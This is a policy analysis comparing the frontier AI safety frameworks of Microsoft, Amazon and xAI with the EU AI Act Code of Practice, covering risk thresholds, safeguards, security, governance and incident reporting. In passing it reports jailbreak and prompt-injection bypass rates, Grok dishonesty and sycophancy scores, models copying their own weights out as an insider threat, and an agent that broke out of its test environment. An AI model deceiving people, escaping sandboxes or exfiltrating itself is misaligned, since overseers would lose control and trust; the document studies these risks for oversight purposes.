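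- 95 per cent interval = 4.5 ± (1.96 × 0.66), or about 3.2 to 5.8 per cent.

The true answer rate could therefore be above the limit. If xAI required the whole interval to lie below 5 per cent, the model could answer at most 38 of the 1,000 queries and still pass. With a larger test of about 6,600 queries, it could answer 4.5 per cent and still meet this stricter rule.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 49 per cent for the version that reasons before answering, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4 and one point below xAI's limit of 50 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 46 to 52 per cent, which extends above the limit. The model still passed under xAI's rule, and the framework did not require further checks. Sycophancy, for which xAI had no limit, rose from 7 per cent to 19 per cent.

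The Code's margin has to cover people getting round the safeguards as well as sampling error. xAI's filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3 per cent of restricted biology queries, and 20 per cent when testers used prompt injection (inserting instructions to throw the system off). For chemistry, the figures were 0 and 12 per cent. These results show how much weakening under attack a margin might have to allow for, although they aren't answer rates, because the model might still refuse a question that the filter let through.

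Microsoft used the words "safety buffer" in a heading, but the paragraph below it did not describe one. Perhaps the buffer was the rule that a released model must rate no higher than medium, which would leave the high level between it and the most dangerous models. That would protect against a large error, but a small one could still give a medium rating to a model that barely qualifies as high. Microsoft partly met the duty, because it planned to match attackers' resources when it tested, which reduces one source of error. Amazon allowed no margin, so a model just under the threshold would count as safely below it.

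### Judging the risks together

A model can stay within the limit for each risk and still be too dangerous overall. If three independent risks each carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 3 per cent. One risk can also increase another, as xAI recognised when it linked hacking skills to loss of control.

xAI's framework nevertheless had no method for combining the risks. xAI's card for Grok 4 concluded that the model "overall presents a low risk" of malicious use and loss of control, which is the kind of verdict the Code requires. But a reader cannot tell how xAI got there from the separate scores. Microsoft did slightly better, because its executives would receive all the ratings and consider whatever risk remained, though it did not explain how they should add the risks up. Amazon considered each threshold separately.

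### Forecasting the next tier

Companies need forecasts because some safeguards take a long time to build. If stronger protection for model weights takes a year to install, a company that expects to reach the next risk tier in nine months should have started three months ago. The European Commission's text allows a forecast to be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and companies may draw on surveys and joint estimates. Companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

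All three companies mentioned something that could have informed a forecast. Microsoft tracked capabilities it thought might emerge in the "short-to-medium term". Amazon was designing stronger security for "the timeframes expected" for models at its thresholds, which suggests that it had dates in mind, but it published none. xAI said it might survey employees about future gains in capability and publish the results. None of this is an estimate of when a model would reach a particular risk tier.

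In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, but said it expected models to cross it "in the near future". The Code would require a more precise forecast and some reasons for it, but readers can still infer from this one that OpenAI will soon need its next set of safeguards.

xAI's later texts show how quickly a forecast can become useful. In December 2025 xAI still said that its models were below a human professional at cyberattacks. Six months later, xAI wrote that frontier models connected to suitable tools could already give attackers meaningful help with planning attacks and developing exploits.

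### When would each company stop?

Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if a model crossed a threshold during training and nobody could find a safeguard that worked. The pause would last until safeguards improved. This promise meets Measure 4.2 for the capabilities Microsoft tracked, though only for models that had gone through its deeper tests.

Amazon promised only to withhold the model from deployment. It could still train the model further and let its own staff use it. This gap matters most for automated AI research, where a company could benefit from the model, and create the danger, without selling it. A model that could replace Amazon's researchers could help build a more dangerous successor while Amazon still followed its framework. The rule also falls short of the Seoul commitments, which cover development as well as deployment.

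xAI's two limits also applied only to deployment. In an emergency, xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would "materially and unjustifiably" make a catastrophe more likely. It had no rule for stopping development. The December version added a review of catastrophic risks before extensive internal use, which is an improvement, but xAI did not say what result would prevent that use.

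Under the Code's rule on development, a company whose model does badly on a test can add safeguards, assess the risk again and continue if the result is acceptable. It does not have to delete the model or abandon the project because of one bad result. A model that would be unsafe on the open market might be acceptable in a well-guarded laboratory, but the company has to make that case before it proceeds.

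### Can benefits make up for risk?

xAI left room for exceptions, writing that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous cyber skills that it would give to certain trusted parties because the model would help defenders more than attackers.

Under xAI's clause, a model's benefits could excuse a bad result, but Microsoft made them an additional requirement. Before release, a model had to rate low or medium risk, and its benefits had to outweigh the remaining risk. A model that rated high would fail however useful it was, and one that rated medium could still fail if it was not useful enough.

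Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, whatever the benefits. But the Code leaves some room for xAI's example, because it lists the balance between attack and defence among the sources of risk. If a release to defenders prevents more attacks than it enables, the company can count that in its risk estimate. The Code also suggests restricting access to vetted users as one safeguard.

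Unrelated benefits are harder to include. For example, a model might speed up cancer research but also make a biological attack much easier. One of the Code's recitals encourages companies to find safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical uses, but this is not permission to accept the risk in exchange for the medical benefits. Since the Code does not define "acceptable", a company might try to write such a trade-off into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

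Companies have good reason to weigh benefits somewhere, because a company that ignored them could withhold a model that would save many lives. The Frontier Model Forum treats the question as unresolved and says it needs public debate as well as technical work. The trouble with xAI's clause was that it let the company estimate the benefits after seeing a bad test result, when it had a finished product and a commercial reason to release it. If companies are going to count benefits, they should set out how they will do so before they run the test.

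### What the 2026 texts say

In February 2026 Microsoft kept its four levels, its rule on pausing and its condition on benefits. It was still researching acceptance criteria for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Models that go through its deeper tests should get a rating for every tracked capability, but Microsoft has no scale for these two. The lack of established tests makes this difficult, but the Code still requires signatories to set tiers for both because they are specified risks. Microsoft could start with rough tiers and a wide margin, then refine them as the tests improve.

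xAI's text changed more. In the version of June 2026, xAI promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, to review the tiers for each category, and to include safety margins. It will proceed with development, release and use only if the risks are acceptable. The clause on benefits has gone. On paper, the stopping rule now matches Measure 4.2, although the steps that xAI says it "may" take if necessary do not include withdrawing a model.

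But xAI does not define any tier, give the size of any margin or include a forecast. It has also dropped both of its numbers, so its framework no longer specifies what score would be too high. xAI still seems to run similar tests, since the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which calls the developer SpaceXAI, has sections on refusing CBRN requests and on a variant of MASK. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly criticizes recent frameworks from five companies, including xAI, for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

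The AI Office may have a fuller version that defines the tiers, since a company can omit sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken its safeguards from the public summary. It is less clear that xAI needed to hide the old limits, which had been public for ten months and would be little help to an attacker. Those limits let anyone see that Grok 4.1 had come within one point of failing, which only xAI and perhaps the AI Office would know under the June text.

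## Which safeguards and security measures already met the Code?

Amazon's security practices already included most of the security measures the Code lists in February 2025. Microsoft described many of the same measures but gave detailed commitments only for its riskiest models. xAI claimed strong protection but explained very little of it. None of the three planned for a model that might try to copy itself out of the company's computers. All three trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but only Amazon promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards worked against malicious users.

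### What a safeguard has to withstand

Commitment 5 has a single Measure, which requires a company's safeguards to suit the risk and withstand attempts to defeat them, for instance with jailbreaks or fine-tuning. The company must also take account of how it releases and distributes the model. The European Commission's text lists optional safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. A company could use all of these and still fail to meet the Measure if a determined user could defeat them.

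The framework must also outline the safeguards required at each risk tier. Microsoft **met** this duty for the risks it tracked. A high rating required encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated thefts. A critical rating would probably add tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data could leave the networks holding the weights. Amazon **partly met** it, with one set of safeguards for its one threshold per risk. xAI had no tiers, so the duty is **not met in the text**.

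### Refusals, filters and staged access

Amazon listed the widest range of safeguards. It removed data that could cause unsafe behaviour, trained its models to refuse, and trained them to resist customers' attempts to undo that work through fine-tuning. Filters then blocked or rewrote dangerous prompts and checked the answers. Amazon can update a filter as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak, which is much faster than retraining the model.

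xAI also used several layers. Its filters watched conversations for the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, and replied with a brief refusal. A question that got past the model's own training might therefore still fail. xAI was less clear about cyberattacks. It listed filters for questions about cyberterrorism, but elsewhere wrote that it relied on its basic refusal policy. It also remarked that its models tended to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training. That is not very reassuring, because a habit that nobody trained on purpose could disappear in the next version without anyone intending it.

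Microsoft's examples of safeguards were refusal training, monitoring for abuse and, in some cases, automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought. They did not include content filters. Microsoft could also limit its more advanced models to a small group of trusted users at first.

Amazon **met** the duty to make safeguards robust because it required them to hold up against malicious users before it released a model. Microsoft and xAI **partly met** it. Microsoft did not promise to test its safeguards by attacking them, and xAI set no standard for passing its jailbreak tests. None of the three promised to test whether fine-tuning could remove the safeguards, which matters mainly for models that customers can retrain.

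Microsoft and xAI also **partly met** the duty to fit safeguards to the method of release. Microsoft said it would tailor security to how it released each model, and xAI gave consumers, businesses and trusted partners different features. Amazon's framework did not cover methods of release, so the duty is **not met in the text**.

### The attacker the Code has in mind

Commitment 6 covers theft of model weights and other unauthorised access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so poor security can undo the safeguards a company adopts under Commitment 5.

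The company first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and anyone else the company expects to attack, given what its models can do now or will soon be able to do.

The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. Over five months, the full budget would come to €20,000 per person per month, which suggests a well-funded criminal team. Under the Code, insiders can be disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies or AI models.

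Appendix 4 sets 25 security objectives and gives a way to achieve each one. A company may substitute its own method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report. The company may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Presumably a thief would gain little from stealing it. The commitment also stops applying once the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

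The exemption could be difficult to apply because the Code has no rule for judging mixed results. A model might, for example, trail the best downloadable model in mathematics and coding but beat it in virology. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret every duty in light of its purpose, which is to manage systemic risk. On that reading, a model should qualify only if it is weaker in the abilities that could cause systemic harm.

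### How the three documents compare with Appendix 4

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Goal | **Partly met.** Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | **Not met in the text.** Does not say which attackers its defences must stop | **Partly met.** A "motivated non-state actor", but no insiders |
| Access control | **Partly met.** Specific limits for high-risk models | **Met.** Hardware tokens, minimal permissions and regular audits | **Not met in the text** |
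| Encryption of weights | **Partly met.** For high-risk models, with no standard given | **Met.** 256-bit encryption | **Not met in the text** |
| Human insiders | **Partly met.** Promises protection but describes no vetting | **Met.** Background checks and monitoring of access | **Not met in the text** |
| A model copying itself out | **Not met in the text** | **Not met in the text** | **Not met in the text** |
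| Outside assurance | **Partly met** | **Partly met** | **Not met in the text** |

Amazon's appendix describes company-wide security, but it covers much of what the Code lists. Staff log in with a hardware token at least once a day, and more sensitive operations can require two people. Amazon monitors for unusual access to code and design documents. The staff who run its data centres cannot access the software on the machines there. Amazon keeps encryption keys in its own certified key-management service, which is probably an acceptable substitute for the dedicated security chip the Code suggests. It also has red teams and round-the-clock security staff.

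Appendix 4 calls for a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights. None of the three companies mentioned keeping track of every copy, though Amazon encrypted the temporary copies that its staff made for experiments.

Microsoft gave fewer details. It said every model that went through its screening would get "robust baseline security protection", but not what the baseline included. It cited several security standards, as well as a RAND report on protecting model weights that the Code also recommends as guidance. Readers can use these sources to guess what the baseline included, but they can't confirm it.

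### Why a list of defences needs a goal

Amazon described its defences but did not say which attackers they had to stop. xAI wrote that its security was "sufficient" to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. This seems similar to the Code's outside attacker but is less precise, because it could mean one hacker or a gang of ten with a million euros. xAI did not mention encryption, access controls or staff vetting, so outsiders could not judge the claim.

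A security goal matters because each defence works only against certain attackers. Strong encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop an engineer who has permission to decrypt it. Requiring two people to approve an operation stops a dishonest employee acting alone, but not two who cooperate. Once a company has named the attackers it wants to stop, its testers can imitate them and check whether the defences are good enough.

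Microsoft came closest to a usable security goal, but its goal covered only "most" cybercrime groups, which might exclude the well-funded team described in the Code. The goal also applied only to models rated high. Microsoft named no attacker for models rated medium, which could still fall under Article 55.

xAI did go beyond Appendix 4 in one respect. It took measures against distillation, in which someone collects a large number of a model's answers or reasoning traces and trains another model on them. This can reproduce advanced abilities without any theft of weights, and for far less computing power than the original model needed. Appendix 4 suggests limiting the rate of a model's output, but only to protect the weights.

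### When the thief is the model

Insider threats under the Code include models that copy their own weights to an outside server or sabotage their developer's work. Appendix 4 suggests running models inside sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach, and checking training data for signs of tampering.

xAI had the clearest reason to include this, because its section on loss of control mentioned the possibility that an AI system might secretly replicate across servers. Yet its paragraph on information security dealt only with outsiders.

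Some of the defences that Amazon and Microsoft listed would hinder a model trying to copy out its own weights as well as a person trying to steal them. Microsoft, for example, physically limits data transfer. If the weights took up one terabyte and the only outbound connection carried one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team time to notice. Amazon's isolated networks and traffic logs might also help.

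Amazon's insider controls fit the Code less well because they were designed for human insiders. If an engineer logs in with a hardware token and asks a coding agent to run experiments overnight, the agent has the engineer's permissions and may need to read the weights. A background check can't screen the agent, and monitoring designed for employees may not flag its behaviour as unusual. This risk may have seemed remote in early 2025. The OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can attack systems its developer never meant it to reach, although it did not steal its own weights.

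### What xAI added in 2026

In its June 2026 framework, xAI promises to keep a documented Security Goal and review it at least once a year. The goal names sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors, so xAI now **meets** Measure 6.1. The goal is more ambitious than Microsoft's 2025 goal because it names state-sponsored attackers.

xAI also says that it encrypts model weights, gives staff access according to their roles, and monitors its systems in real time to prevent unauthorised transfers. It bases its standards on NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' systems. That is a sensible foundation for access control, but the standard is not specific to model weights and does not treat the model as a possible attacker. xAI does test its agents in controlled sandboxes. It does not say whether similar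 barriers surround the models that its own staff use every day, so it only **partly meets** the duty on self-copying.

The security goal alone does not show that xAI could stop an attack by a state. Under the Code, xAI must explain to the AI Office how its defences meet the goal, and that explanation would be much more informative than the list of attackers.

### What happens when anyone can download the model?

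On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, and published its weights (Amazon, 2026). Customers can run it on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. They can also use it through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Amazon can filter every prompt and block abusive customers on Bedrock, but not on downloaded copies.

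Amazon's download page gives two commands that install the necessary software and start the model. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) puts the model at 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is too much for a laptop, but a group with a budget close to that of the Code's outside attacker could probably rent a suitable server.

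Most of the safeguards in the 2025 frameworks would not survive a download:

| Safeguard | Who listed it in 2025 | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | Amazon | Still helps, but a user can train the knowledge back in |
| Refusal training | All three | Works until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Training to resist fine-tuning | Amazon | May raise the cost of an attack, but the attacker can keep trying |
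| System prompts (standing instructions) | xAI | The user can replace them |
| Input and output filters | Amazon and xAI | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring for abuse | All three | The company no longer sees how people use the model |
| Staged access | Microsoft and xAI | Useful only before the weights are public |

Whether Ergo falls under the Code depends first on its training compute. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. KIberblick gives Ergo's active parameters as 55 billion, so it would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size. Amazon could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but its own results could support either side. Ergo scored 21 per cent on scientific tasks where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored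 68 per cent, but it narrowly beat Astra on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Publishing the weights would not exempt Ergo, because the Act's concessions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. KIberblick also says that Amazon's licence isn't an open-source licence.

If Ergo is covered, Commitment 6 stopped applying when Amazon published the weights, but Commitment 5 still applies. The Code doesn't forbid open release and lists public weights as one way to give evaluators access, but it also lists withholding the weights at first as a safeguard. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't recall the model, because it can't delete the copies others have downloaded.

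Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little risk because people can already download a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument has some force, since Kimi leads on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. But Ergo leads on a few coding tests, and Amazon reports that Ergo finishes a typical software task in 14 minutes, compared with Kimi's 22. That speed would also help an attacker who needed many attempts. Coding scores aren't enough to determine how much either model would help with a cyberattack, so Amazon would need to test both models directly, with their refusals removed.

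Amazon's 2025 framework already implied that the company could publish the weights of a model such as Ergo only if the model stayed below every threshold without safeguards. For any model over a threshold, the framework required security measures to keep attackers from reaching the weights and stripping out the safeguards. Amazon cannot keep attackers from reaching weights it has published.

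## Who inside each company answered for the risks?

In 2025 Microsoft came closest to the division of responsibility that the Code sets out, with board oversight, internal audit and executives who approved releases. Amazon named two senior officers and its lawyers as the people to be told about a dangerous model, but it named no board committee or auditor. xAI wrote that it designated "risk owners" but did not say who they were. It promised staff who raised concerns more protection than Amazon did, but that promise is missing from its June 2026 text.

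### The four responsibilities

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory defines who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company, and describes the arrangement in its framework. The European Commission's text separates four responsibilities and gives a model structure for them:

- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, supervises the company's whole system for assessing and reducing risk. Another suitable independent body can do this instead.
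- **Ownership.** The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, manage that risk and the response to serious incidents. They give narrower responsibilities to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with the risk work, checks it and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also run research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk.
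- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the system is adequate. An internal audit function supports this work, and so do outsiders as appropriate.

The head of product is a sensible person to hold responsible for a product's dangers because they can delay a launch or pay for a better filter, which an adviser cannot. The other three responsibilities exist because the head of product also wants to launch. If one executive held all four, nobody else would have to review the decision. Suppose a model does worse than expected on a cyber test a week before release, and the head of product decides to go ahead. A chief risk officer with no sales target can object. An auditor can later check whether the company ran all the tests it had promised, and a board committee can act on the auditor's report.

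The Code presumes that a company complies with Measure 8.1 if it follows the Code's model division of responsibilities in all four respects, as appropriate for its risks. A company may divide the work differently to suit its size and structure, but it must show that its arrangement is clear and covers the same responsibilities. Smaller firms may, for example, replace the committee with one board member or let the monitoring executive also run research. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are unlikely to qualify for these easier terms.

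Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company promotes a healthy risk culture, in which those people take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. The Code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company does not have to show all of them.

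### Who had each responsibility in 2025

The table compares the roles in the three frameworks with the Code's model. "Doubtful" means that the company mentioned someone who might fit a role but did not give that person all of its responsibilities.

| Responsibility | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | **Filled.** The board | **Empty** | **Empty** |
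| Ownership | **Doubtful.** Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | **Filled.** Senior vice president of the model team | **Doubtful.** "Risk owners", with no office named |
| Support and monitoring | **Doubtful.** Chief Responsible AI Officer | **Doubtful.** Chief Security Officer | **Empty** |
| Assurance | **Filled.** Internal audit | **Empty** | **Empty** |

All three companies **partly met** Measure 8.1, Microsoft by a wide margin and xAI only just.

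Microsoft's two filled cells both depend on one sentence, which placed the framework under the company's general corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". The sentence identifies who would do the work, but not which board committee would be involved or how often the auditors would look at frontier models.

Microsoft's Executive Officers had the final say on releasing a model. They also had to judge whether staff had made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do, a useful check on a team that might prefer easy tests. But these officers ran Microsoft's AI governance programme, while the Code's approach is to give ownership of risks to the people who run research and products. The officers therefore look more like monitors with a veto. Microsoft also let them delegate the decision without saying to whom, so a product executive could in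 principle have approved their own model.

Microsoft's framework gave its Chief Responsible AI Officer only one task, reviewing changes to the company's practices before it adopted them. This review makes it harder for a product team to weaken the rules quietly, but it doesn't include monitoring models. Microsoft had enough senior people to cover the four responsibilities but had not quite matched each responsibility to a person.

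### Could Amazon's security chief be the independent monitor?

Amazon's testers would report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president of the team that built the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" would then approve the plan for safeguards and later make the go or no-go decision. The senior vice president is a natural owner of the risk because he or she runs the work that creates it.

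The Chief Security Officer is the best candidate for the monitoring role. The Code disqualifies executives responsible for certain core activities, but security is probably not one of them. Someone this senior could also object to a launch and expect to be heard.

The job Amazon gave its Chief Security Officer is too small, however, because the officer would automatically hear about a model only after it had crossed a threshold. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite had stayed below all three thresholds, so the framework did not require testers to report their results on either model to the officer, including the finding that Nova 2.0 Lite gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks. The officer may well have heard about that finding anyway during the launch process, but a monitor should not have to rely on that.

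A security chief who is responsible for protecting the model weights would also have a conflict of interest, because he or she would be checking his or her own work on theft. The conflict is milder than a product executive's would be, and Amazon could address it by having someone else review the security measures. The lawyers are not a substitute, because advising a company on its legal position is different from assessing whether a model is dangerous.

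Amazon's term "senior leadership" is also vague. It could mean three people or thirty, and could include the senior vice president whose team built the model. Amazon did not require anyone to tell the board, even before releasing a model that had crossed a threshold.

### What "risk owners" leaves open

xAI covered the division of responsibility in one sentence. It said that it integrated "the approach of designating risk owners", who would be responsible for mitigating the risks it identified. A risk owner could be a vice president with the power to stop a release or a junior engineer who looks after a filter. xAI did not say who decided on releases either. It listed a regular review of whether it was following its framework, which is a form of assurance, but named nobody to carry out the review or read the result.

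Other developers were more specific. According to the G42 framework quoted by METR, the Emirati company has a governance board of four: the general counsel, the head of technology risk and the two leaders of its responsible AI work. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Naming the responsible office takes one line of text, and without that line neither staff nor the AI Office can tell from the framework whom to ask when something goes wrong.

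### What Microsoft and Amazon told the OECD

Through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, AI companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. These are the companies' own accounts, but they cover practices that the frameworks leave out.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) describes a Responsible AI Council that meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its members include corporate vice presidents, each accountable for how their part of the company follows the responsible AI policies. Some of them represent engineering, so they fit the Code's idea of ownership better than the officers in the framework do.

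The same answers also provide evidence on oversight and monitoring. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular reports and gives guidance, so Microsoft has the kind of committee the Code describes. For monitoring, Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI, which defines roles and leads reviews of high-impact uses, and a red team that tests the highest-risk models independently of the product teams. Scott is probably too close to development to be the independent monitor. Smith or Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, might qualify if Microsoft gave one of them that job in writing.

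It is unclear how much of this attention goes to frontier models. The council is responsible for everything from software that helps radiologists write reports to the voice in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It meets four times a year, so it could easily miss a model that went from first test to release between two meetings.

Amazon's answers to the OECD, from October 2025, add less. A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policies and compliance, while other teams set requirements for the people who build AI products and assess their progress. This is monitoring work, and it is better evidence for that cell than the Chief Security Officer's role, but Amazon did not say which executive was in charge of it. The OECD had also asked how risk management was embedded in the company's governance, and Amazon mentioned neither the board nor internal audit. As a listed company, Amazon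 already has a board with an audit committee, so it would only need to assign the task to existing bodies and document it.

### Staff, money and computing power

None of the three frameworks described how management would oversee resources for risk work, so Measure 8.2 is **not met in the text** of any of them. All three companies had promised enough resources in paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments.

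Microsoft has at least published some numbers on staffing and reviews. It told the OECD that its responsible AI community had grown by 33 per cent since its 2024 transparency report, to more than 540 employees, over half of them full-time. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week, and reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare.

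Microsoft handles this volume by having employees answer a few factual questions about a product. The answers determine which requirements the product has to satisfy. This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but the level of scrutiny then depends partly on answers from people who may want a quick launch. Microsoft says it has added quality control to the process.

These figures cover every kind of AI product, so they do not show how many people or how much computing power Microsoft uses to test its most capable models for systemic risk. The AI Office would need to know that under Measure 8.2. Amazon gave the OECD several figures for outside research, including £5 million for an alignment project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, but none for its own governance staff.

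### Could staff raise the alarm?

Employees often know about a skipped test or a weak filter long before anyone outside the company does. Of the three companies' 2025 frameworks, xAI's was the broadest on employees reporting such problems.

| Provision for staff | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Yes, for the framework and AI governance generally | For security concerns | Yes, for breaches of the framework |
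| Anonymous reports | Yes | None promised | Yes |
| Protection from retaliation | Yes | None promised | Yes |
| Going to a government agency | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Protected, for imminent threats to public safety |

In its security appendix, Amazon told staff "when in doubt, escalate" and described a "no blame" approach. This guidance is clear for an engineer who finds an exposed password, but less helpful for one who thinks a model's biology test was too easy. "No blame" is also a narrower promise than protection from retaliation, because it reassures people who admit their own mistakes, while the person most at risk is usually someone reporting a manager's decision.

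xAI's provision on government agencies had a narrow trigger. Suppose an employee discovers that xAI launched a model without testing its filters against jailbreaks. That is a serious weakness, but no attack is under way, so the employee could use the internal channel and might not be protected in going to a regulator. The Code's example of good practice has no such limit. It covers anyone who gives the competent authorities work-related information about systemic risks, as long as the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. EU law on whistleblowers also applies alongside the Code, so for people whom that law covers, protection does not depend on what a company wrote in its framework.

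All three companies partly met Measure 8.3, since a reporting channel is only one part of a risk culture. Microsoft told the OECD that 99 per cent of its employees had completed an ethics course that included responsible AI, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether they would dare to challenge a launch. The anonymous survey that the Code suggests would be more informative. Only xAI's framework included a staff survey, and its questions were to be about future developments in AI.

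### Roles in the 2026 texts

In February 2026, Microsoft kept the same decision-makers and the same sentence on audit and board oversight, so the two doubtful cells remain doubtful. It expanded its text on staff concerns. Microsoft now encourages all employees to report concerns, states that it protects those who do, and teaches the importance of speaking up in an annual course. With these additions, Microsoft **meets** Measure 8.3. It has since updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI.

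Microsoft also says in its transparency report that the 2026 changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, it was already following some practices that the 2025 version left out, and the same could be true of Amazon and xAI.

xAI's text moved the other way. The governance section that xAI put into force in June 2026 is one paragraph of two sentences. xAI says that it has internal structures designed to meet the applicable laws, and that it carries out legal and compliance reviews to make sure its risk management follows the framework. Those reviews could count as monitoring or as assurance, depending on who conducts them, but xAI names no executive, committee or office. The unnamed risk owners are still there, now in the section on incidents, and they also watch for imminent threats.

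xAI's framework no longer includes its earlier promises on anonymous staff reports, retaliation and whistleblowing. It still lists "employee escalation" among the ways xAI may learn of an incident, and it mentions anonymous reporting channels as one possible method of monitoring models after release, without saying that they are for staff. xAI therefore still **partly meets** Measures 8.1 and 8.3, but it promises less on staff concerns than it did before it adopted the Code's terms.

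It is strange that xAI left out the four responsibilities when it copied so much else from the Code. The AI Office may have a longer version of the framework that includes them, but the title of the executive who monitors risk doesn't seem sensitive enough to leave out of the public version.

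## What would they have to report to the AI Office, and how fast?

A signatory of the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must file a report on each covered model by the day it launches. In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each had some way to learn about and respond to incidents, but none promised to tell the AI Office, gave a deadline or listed what a report would contain. They were closer to the Code on publishing test results, although most of what the Code requires goes to the AI Office in confidence.

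### What makes an incident serious

Article 55 of the AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
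- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code specifies that harm to health includes mental health. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

That addition could be disputed, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company that had lost its weights might argue that nothing on the Act's list had happened yet. This would be a weak defence, because losing weights that cost a great deal to train may itself be serious harm to property, and the company accepted the duty when it signed. But official guidance doesn't settle the point. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that it applies only to high-risk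 AI systems.

A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, does not need its own report. If a filter stops someone from getting instructions for a nerve agent, the company has no deadline to report it. The company may still have to update its Model Report if the attempt revealed a weakness in its safeguards.

### How long a company has

The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

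| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a theft, probably because a cyberattack can spread while the company investigates, and it can take time to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. The Act already sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, and the Code added the five-day limit for cybersecurity. That limit is more lenient than EU data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

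The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If attackers disable a company's computers on 1 March, and the police tell an AI developer on 20 April that its model wrote part of the malicious code, the developer's first report is due by 25 April. The report is due even without proof, as long as the developer reasonably suspects that the model contributed.

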